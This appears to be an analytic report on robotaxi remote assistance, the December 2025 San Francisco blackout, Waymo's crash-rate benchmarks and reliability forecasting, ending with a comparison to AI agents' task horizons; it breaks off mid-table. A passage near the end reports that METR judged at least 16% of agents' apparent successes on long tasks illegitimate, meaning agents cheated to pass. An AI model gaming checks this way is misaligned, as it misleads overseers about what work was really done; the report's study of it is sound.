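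None of this holds when many cars ask for the same reason at the same time. Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blackout, and each reaches a dark traffic light every two minutes and asks whether to go. If the cars never had to wait for an answer, they would send 6.7 requests a second, but 70 agents can answer only 2.3. The queue would grow until each car waited more than three minutes at every dark light. Keeping up would take at least 200 agents. If the cars asked at only one dark light in ten, 70 would be more than enough.

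### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and the outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early in its driverless service, out of caution. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

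Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that it detected the first dark signals that day around noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to rise far above the usual number, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or recalling them to depots.

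The city's records show problems earlier than that. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, describes three cases in which a Waymo obstructed an emergency response:

- At 2:20 p.m., the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to make room for other crews.
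- A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a building fire reported at 5:32 p.m. The city sent an electronic message to keep out of the area at once, but 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The true number of incidents was probably higher, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

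Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Stopping new rides doesn't clear the streets, because cars still have to find somewhere to park or return to base past the same dark signals. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking one another, so the order in which agents freed them mattered. A system that handles each request separately can't easily account for that.

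Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on January 9 that Waymo had refused to give regulators the number of stopped cars, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more in situations that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more.

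The 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a car that eventually drives on may have blocked an ambulance first. However, Waymo's count also includes cars that were caught in ordinary congestion unrelated to dark traffic signals. The company has not published how long the stops lasted.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a 30-second session, 70 agents could have handled them all in about 50 minutes, but too many requests came at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

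Waymo is trying to reduce the number of requests its cars send. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo product director told the city's supervisors that the company can now mark a region as having a blackout, and that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also triggers an alert, so that managers can act sooner. Preventing requests should work better than hiring enough staff for the worst day, since the requests cause the queue. But the cars will make more decisions at dark junctions without checking with a person, so Waymo needs evidence that they make them well.

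The repair also covers only one kind of disruption. After an earthquake, cars might need remote help with rubble, cracked roads and people directing traffic, and some might have no connection to remote staff. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman arguing that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would have more capacity. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies".

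Zoox described a more general safeguard in its letter to Markey. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when the staff are overloaded. This limits a queue whatever its cause, but an operator has to act before the cars are stuck.

### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that remote assistance is safe only if a company gets four things right.

Remote staff can help only if the car detects that it needs them. Koopman considers this a huge technical challenge because learned systems can be overconfident. For instance, the Waymos that missed the closure signs in Phoenix had nothing to trigger a request for help, so more remote staff would not have made a difference.

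The agent has to understand the scene, including what happened before the car asked for help. A live view may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground has fallen or been hit, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. This matters most after a crash. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed the collision. Pulling over is usually sensible, but when a Cruise car did so after a collision in 2023, it dragged a woman who was trapped underneath.

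The agent also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Koopman thinks understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer, but longer sessions reduce the number of requests staff can handle. If the average session took two minutes instead of 30 seconds, Waymo's staff could handle at most one request every 11 miles, rather than one every 2.8. Giving operators more control involves a similar trade-off. Tesla's operators can move a car that advice alone would leave stuck, but they can also drive it into a fence.

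Finally, agents must rarely make mistakes that the car can't correct. Companies try to prevent such mistakes with training and checks. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, and Waymo immediately suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. These measures are sensible, but no company told Markey how often its agents are wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

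All seven companies told Markey that their cars would not follow unsafe advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that waited before taking a remote agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car's own sensors could detect the cyclist, so it had independent evidence that the path was unsafe.

In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The car had requested help because it couldn't identify the bus's signals with confidence, so it was poorly equipped to detect the mistake. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear, but it can't use the same check on a fact it has requested from an agent.

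Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had made the picture out of date. Neither explanation seems likely, because the agent was in Novi, Michigan, and the Waymo had waited long enough for four other vehicles to pass the bus. A simple human error is more plausible, although the NTSB's account is preliminary.

For questions like this, a company could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, and have the car wait if they don't. If each agent were wrong once in 1,000 answers and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in a million. But glare or an awkward camera angle could mislead both, so the gain would be smaller. Using a second agent would also double the staff time for those requests, but they should be a small share of the total.

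### Whether the industry has given up on the tail

Koopman believes that driverless-car companies have "already admitted defeat" on handling every edge case in software. In his view, today's robotaxi is a hybrid of computer and human driver, and the remote agents are essential to safety, even though the companies describe their help as optional advice. He objects only to companies playing down the human role, not to the hybrid itself.

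The companies reply that their cars stay safe without an answer from remote staff. Aurora's safety rules require that an unanswered request not affect a lorry's safety, and the lorry would, for example, pull off the freeway. Waymo's and Zoox's agents play no part in avoiding an imminent collision. The Austin case partly supports this reply, because the car had stopped correctly for the bus and would presumably have stayed there if nobody had answered.

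But a car that is safe while it waits for an answer may not be safe if the answer is wrong. Waiting can also cause harm without a collision, such as when a car stopped in a traffic lane delays an ambulance. Koopman is therefore right that agents affect safety. It is less clear whether the companies have given up on making their cars handle rare situations themselves. Motional uses agents' decisions as training data so that its cars will need less help, and Waymo reports that its requests per mile have fallen. A company that had given up would have little reason to reduce its cars' need for help, but without published rates, outsiders cannot tell how fast that need is shrinking.

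A driverless taxi business can work even if its cars still need remote help. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, while safety drivers covering 4 million miles a week at 25 mph would work 160,000 hours. At an illustrative $40 an hour, the agents would cost about $1.20 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, compared with $16 for safety drivers. Waymo could double its remote staff and still save most of the cost of a driver, so it can afford more spare capacity for days when many cars need help at once.

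## What the operating record shows

Waymo's is the only driverless fleet that has driven far enough, and published enough about its mileage, for outsiders to calculate useful crash rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, but the distance is still too short to show whether they kill fewer people.

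### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% |
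| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The two columns of crash counts are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes, such as 55 fewer serious-injury crashes. Waymo includes crashes that were not its car's fault and classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car.

Three serious crashes is a small number, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 90%.

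The results have held up as the fleet has grown. After about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, 83% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes. The 92% reduction also implies about three serious-injury crashes, so the fleet apparently had no more of them over the next 100 million miles.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, counts vehicles in crashes, and applies the 32% correction for unreported injury crashes.

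The last step adjusts for location, because robotaxis spend more of their time in busy districts than the average driver does. Waymo (2025) introduced this adjustment in October 2024, according to its release notes. It divides each city into small areas and calculates:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in an area × human crash rate in that area)

Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 4.8, the rate people would have with that same mix of driving. A fleet with 1.2 crashes per million miles would have 75% fewer than the benchmark and 57% fewer than the city average. The 75% figure is fairer because the fleet drives more in busy traffic, but it depends on good estimates of how far people drive in each small area.

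The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo's fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average driver does. Human crash rates are higher at night, so the comparison probably understates Waymo's improvement over human drivers.

The benchmark's age may make Waymo's safety advantage look larger than it is. The data files that Waymo released in 2025 use a benchmark labelled 2022, and US roads have become safer since then. If the human injury-crash rate had fallen by 20%, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 78% instead of 82%. Removing the correction for unreported crashes alone would lower the reduction from 82% to 74%.

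### Which crashes became rarer

The improvement varies a great deal between types of injury crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
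| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided were of the kind that happen at intersections. The cars don't run red lights because they are drunk or distracted, and they can slow down when another driver runs one. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

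*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of crashes up to 2024, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance. It still counts against the suspicion that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other vehicles hit them, since such braking should have raised the rate.

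The airbag figures fit the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that deployed an airbag in any vehicle than human-driven cars did, and 95% fewer that deployed an airbag in their own vehicle. In most of Waymo's airbag crashes, only airbags in other vehicles deployed, as one would expect when another driver hits a Waymo from behind.

### Independent checks

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. They took the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates and read the written account of each crash. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on the answer or settle it in discussion.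 They judged that 22% of 736 crashes were possibly reportable.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate on surface streets in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes in just over half a million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, so the early result was probably due to chance.

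The main weakness of the method is that it relies on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. Teoh and colleagues checked this by looking at how often the police had been involved, and concluded that they had probably overcounted Waymo's reportable crashes. Their figures don't clearly support that. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers had judged too minor to be reported, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted as reportable. If the same shares apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, the count rises from 64 to about 83, and the reduction falls from 68% to 59%. This may understate the reduction, since people may be quicker to call the police about a robotaxi.

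The two studies use very different human rates, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate is 1.27. The IIHS figure has no correction for unreported crashes and covers the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs. A deliberately severe test is to compare all of Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026, whether or not anyone told the police, with the lower IIHS rates:

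| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Reduction against Waymo's benchmark | Reduction against the IIHS human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 90% | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 65% | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 84% | 63% |

Waymo's rate is lower in every city even on this test, though the size of the improvement depends heavily on the benchmark. For injuries on surface streets, Waymo has easily met the target of being 10% safer than the average driver, and it probably meets a stricter target too. Excluding drink-driving deaths lowers the national death rate by about 30%. If the benchmark for serious injuries were lowered by 30%, Waymo's rate would still be 93% below it.

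Part of the drop in injuries is unrelated to driving skill, because nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty and there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers all operators, estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes fell by about as much as its injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars account for only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes per mile.

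Insurance claims are a separate source of evidence. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, and Waymo compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers in the same postal areas. In 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. When the comparison included only human drivers of newer cars (model years 2018 to 2021), the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

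Liability claims largely leave out crashes that were somebody else's fault, which probably helps explain why they fell further than Waymo's crash counts. They also don't depend on anyone's reading of a crash report. But Waymo took part in the research, and all these studies rely on the company's own mileage figures.

### Deaths

At the 2024 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet's record has to be compared with vehicles in fatal crashes, though, and human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 of these in about 222 billion miles on surface streets:

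4,895 ÷ 222 billion × 271.3 million ≈ 6

Waymo's cars were in two known fatal crashes during that period. In January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting in traffic in San Francisco when a speeding vehicle hit another, which ran into the back of the Waymo. NBC Bay Area reported that the collision killed one person and injured seven. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit and killed the rider and drove away, according to Boing Boing (2025).

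A third fatal crash happened after the period ended, on August 7, 2026, when a vehicle in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Reyes Law, a law firm that reviewed the records through August, also counted three fatal crashes and found no proof that a Waymo had caused a death. Much of what is known about the first two crashes comes from Waymo's spokespeople.

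Two fatal crashes is a third of the expected six, but a fleet that only matched human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The true rate could be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it. The expected number is also uncertain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, so its cars may drive on streets where fatal crashes are rarer. That would lower the expected number, while its night driving would raise it.

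The count includes crashes in which the Waymo was standing still or yielding. The six expected crashes also include cases in which the human driver did nothing wrong, so dropping the blameless cases from only one side would bias the comparison.

Both of the earlier fatal crashes should be among Waymo's three serious ones, since that category includes deaths. The reduction in fatal crashes so far is only about two thirds, compared with 95% for all serious crashes. At 4 million miles a week, the number of fatal crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance rises by between four and five a year, so a two-thirds reduction could become statistically clear within a year or two. One more crash could also change these figures. In November 2026, an oncoming car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix at speed, which left the other driver in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's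 *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

### What the crash counts leave out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven few freeway miles. It therefore provides no evidence about freeways, where the cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. None of the five areas it covers gets much snow, and the data do not yet include the newer service areas.

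Crash counts also omit dangerous or disruptive behaviour that ends without a collision, including the illegal passes of school buses that led to a recall. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building. Judging this kind of harm would require data on how many blockages occur, how long they last and how often human drivers cause the same delay.

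Federal data on minor crashes have also become less useful. Since June 2025, companies generally don't have to report a crash that injured no one and caused $1,000 or less in damage, unless their car struck something or no other vehicle was involved. Waymo stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with a benchmark for human drivers because no data on human drivers follow the same rule.

### Tesla and Cruise

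Tesla's robotaxi record is much shorter and harder to interpret. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a Tesla observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). Crashes from that period reflect how the cars performed with supervision. Tesla later removed the observers from some cars, though its remote operators can still take direct control at low speed.

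In July 2026, Tesla told investors that its unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Waymo covers that distance in less than a day. At the IIHS human rate, drivers would have only one or two police-reported crashes over 380,000 miles, and about a fifth of the time they would have none. If "notable" means involving a serious injury, a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 92% chance of having no notable incidents over that distance.

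The crash reports don't settle the question either. That same month, Tesla filed four more with NHTSA, including one classed as a collision under a remote operator (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab had been in eight crashes by November, within two months of its launch (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). The newsletter writer Motorhead finds that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have grown faster than its mileage, and counts five interventions by remote operators (2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). These findings are a reason for concern, but eight crashes could be a bad record or an ordinary one, depending on how far the Cybercabs drove and how severe the crashes were.

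IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise to compare with Waymo's because it had no comparable mileage. By its count, Cruise's cars had 41 possibly reportable crashes in driverless operation, 38 of them in 2023 before the company stopped driverless operation in October. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 such crashes that year in about 9 million miles. To match Waymo's 2023 crash rate in San Francisco, where most of Cruise's crashes happened, Cruise would have had to drive almost 16 million miles in ten months. Its crash rate may well have been higher than Waymo's.

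IIHS wants federal rules to require every company to report its miles each month, broken down by location and by whether anyone was supervising the car. It also wants crash reports to distinguish remote driving from remote advice. Both changes would be especially useful for assessing Tesla, whose fleet has operated with observers on board, with remote operators who can drive, and with neither in control.

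## Estimating the work left after a successful demonstration

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in a Google driverless car in about 2014. The car made no mistakes, and he thought driverless cars were very close. Google's project, by then called Waymo, did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020.

Three numbers give a rough forecast of the work left after a good demonstration: how often the car fails now, how often it can be allowed to fail in service, and how fast it is improving. The demonstration is weak evidence of the current failure rate and does not show how fast the car is improving.

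### The march of nines

Karpathy said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine of reliability, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the last. He recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. He trusts demonstrations prepared for an audience least, and trusts them a little more when visitors can try the system themselves.

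His rule is about the amount of work, so a developer with more money and engineers should get through each nine faster. Google spent about $1.1 billion on the project between 2009 and 2015, and Waymo has since raised about $27.1 billion, according to the technical overview *Waymo*. But the Zipf model implies that each nine needs many times more data than the last. The work per nine would stay constant only if developers got better at finding and using rare examples about as fast as the amount of data needed grew.

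### Counting the doublings

Let a critical failure be one that would have injured somebody if no safety driver had taken over. Suppose a prototype has one every 100 miles, and the target is one every million miles, close to the average distance between police-reported injury crashes for a US vehicle. The number of times the distance has to double is:

doublings = log₂(target distance ÷ present distance) = log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 13.3

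The four nines in the example would take 6.6 years at two doublings a year, or 13.3 years at one. Each nine equals 3.3 doublings, so Karpathy's two or three nines in five years equal 1.3 to 2 doublings a year. At that pace, four nines would take about 7 to 10 years.

| Miles per critical failure now | Target in miles | Doublings | Years at two a year | Years at one a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 16.6 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
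| 100 | 1 million | 13.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 10 million | 16.6 | 8.3 | 16.6 |

A tenfold error in the starting point changes the forecast by 1.7 years at the faster pace or 3.3 years at the slower one. A twofold error in the pace doubles or halves the forecast.

A demonstration leaves both the current failure rate and the pace of improvement uncertain. By the rule of three, a 30-mile drive without a critical failure rules out only rates above one per 10 miles, so it is consistent with every row of the table. To estimate the pace of improvement, a forecaster needs failure counts from at least two periods, on similar roads and with the same definition of a failure.

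### Google's project as a check

California's disengagement reports are the closest thing to a long public data series on Google's project, now Waymo, but they count takeovers, not critical failures. In 2010, Google's cars completed ten 100-mile routes without a takeover, with retries allowed. If they needed a takeover about every 100 miles then, the rate Waymo reported for the year to November 2020, one every 29,945 miles, is about a 300-fold improvement, or 8.2 doublings in ten years.

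That is about 0.8 doublings a year, slower than either pace in the table. But the team had chosen the 2010 routes in advance, the later cars drove on different roads, and California's definition left out some takeovers. The true pace could have been considerably faster or slower.

The formula can also be checked against the dates of actual driverless operation. Starting from one critical failure per 100 miles in 2010, it predicts one per million miles in about 2017 at two doublings a year and about 2023 at one. If only one takeover in ten was critical, the predicted dates are 2015 and 2020. In 2015, Google gave a blind man a ride on public roads in Austin with nobody else in the car. Waymo began driverless tests near Phoenix in 2017, public service there in 2020 and driverless operation in San Francisco in 2022.

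The forecast fits this history, but its eight-year range would fit many others too. The milestones also reflect when a company chose to launch in a limited area, and a new kind of road can bring back failures that looked solved, as Waymo found on freeways.

Developers find failures sooner when their cars drive more. Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) announced that the company's cars had driven 10 million miles on public roads, in 25 cities, after nine years of work. Waymo's current fleet drives the same distance in two and a half weeks.

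A forecaster also needs a measure that can keep improving as the software does. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has stayed at 82% as its fleet has grown, but the software may still have improved, because its cars can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Doublings of reliability should therefore be measured using only failures that the car could have avoided.

### Building up from driver assistance

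Waymo argued in August 2026 that improving a driver-assistance system until it no longer needs a driver is a "false summit". In its view, human supervisors and simulations may inadvertently hide the difficulty of unfamiliar situations, so a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving. Waymo wants developers to design a car for driverless operation from the start, test it on closed courses and then improve it through driving with nobody inside.

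If a driver-assistance system has a critical failure every 10,000 miles, an average US driver sees one about every nine months and might mistake the system for a nearly finished driverless car. It is still two nines short of one failure per million miles. Gaining those two nines would take another 3.3 to 6.6 years if the distance between failures doubles once or twice a year.

Supporters of the driver-assistance route point to its scale and income. Road to Autonomy's *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber* reports 1.48 million subscriptions to Tesla's supervised system, up 56% in a year, and suggests that profits from such systems could speed up the development of driverless ones. If each subscriber drove as far as the average US driver and used the system for half that distance, it would cover about 10 billion miles a year. That is nearly 50 times the mileage of Waymo's present fleet,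 so Tesla could encounter rare situations nearly 50 times as often. Karpathy also considers Tesla's approach more scalable, though he used to run it.

Supervised miles help developers find rare situations, and Waymo itself relied on safety drivers for years. But these miles are much weaker evidence than unsupervised miles of how the car would drive alone. Tesla's unsupervised record is still too short to show whether its larger supervised fleet has produced a safe driverless car.

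Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo because of its head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still make a faster approach possible. Waymo's record is good evidence that its approach works, but it can't rule out others.

### What AI agents do often and what they do reliably

Karpathy applies the same lesson to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. In October 2025 he expected it to take about a decade before people could use an agent as they would an employee or an intern. He also expected that agents, like robotaxis, would need remote staff, raise insurance questions and face some equivalent of the people who put traffic cones on the cars.

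METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes between frequent and reliable success when it measures agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it should succeed four times out of five. METR measures length by how long a human expert takes, and most of the tasks involve software.

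Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as accessed in October 2026, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it lists 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But its fitted curve allows a rough extrapolation:

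failures ÷ successes = (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k

The two horizons for Mythos Preview give a *k* of about 0.8, and the formula then gives these lengths:

| Success rate | Task length for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% (extrapolated) | 12 seconds |

The estimates in the last two rows could be very inaccurate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so the curve is unreliable for short tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was also much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Similarly, one doubling of the distance a car drives between failures may be much harder than another.

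Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If *k* stays at 0.8, a tenfold cut in failures on a task of fixed length takes about four doublings, or 15 months. Each nine would then take as long as the last, as in Karpathy's march of nines, but he says Tesla needed 20 to 30 months per nine.

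The pace of growth in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Agents do worse on ordinary work, where instructions are vaguer and success is harder to judge. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real research tasks. Faisal reports these as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam addresses.

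Other tests also found weaknesses in judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. AI models also designed evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But these abilities are improving too. Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

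### Why many tasks need fewer nines

An agent can be useful long before it is as reliable as a driverless car. Suppose a person checks its work and redoes the task whenever it has failed. The agent saves time if:

time to check < chance of success × time to do the task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At that rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time if checking the result takes less than 83 minutes, but a car that completed 46% of its trips safely would be useless.

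The success rate also depends heavily on the task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for running models. A user can delegate the checks and keep the coding, much as a robotaxi company restricts where its cars drive.

Retrying also helps, but less than you might expect from a 50% success rate. On tasks near its 50% horizon, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, three attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 63%. If it had even odds on every task and each attempt were independent, three attempts would raise the rate to 88%.

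Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, raised further objections to the comparison. He argued that self-driving developers spent years on basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already provide to some extent. Copying software also doesn't require building another car, and many tasks allow time to run a larger, slower model. Karpathy doubted how much general models already provide, but he agreed that working with "bits" is far easier than working in the physical world. The speed of progress in 2026 supports Patel on this point.

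When a computer can check the answers to a task, users can reject failures and developers can train models on the results, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Both uses depend on a sound check. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% illegitimate. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

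Karpathy's comparison is strongest for software that people depend on, where one mistake can leak millions of people's records. Agents also do a lot of work quickly, so even rare mistakes can happen often. Suppose an agent makes one catastrophic mistake in the amount of work a person does in seven years, or 14,000 hours. A company running 1,000 such agents, each five times as fast as a person, would have a catastrophic mistake about every three hours.

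### What makes the tail costly

The number of nines a task needs depends on how severe a failure is, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly someone must react and how open the environment is.

| Feature | Driverless car | Agent that can change live systems | Agent that drafts code for review |
|---|---|---|---|
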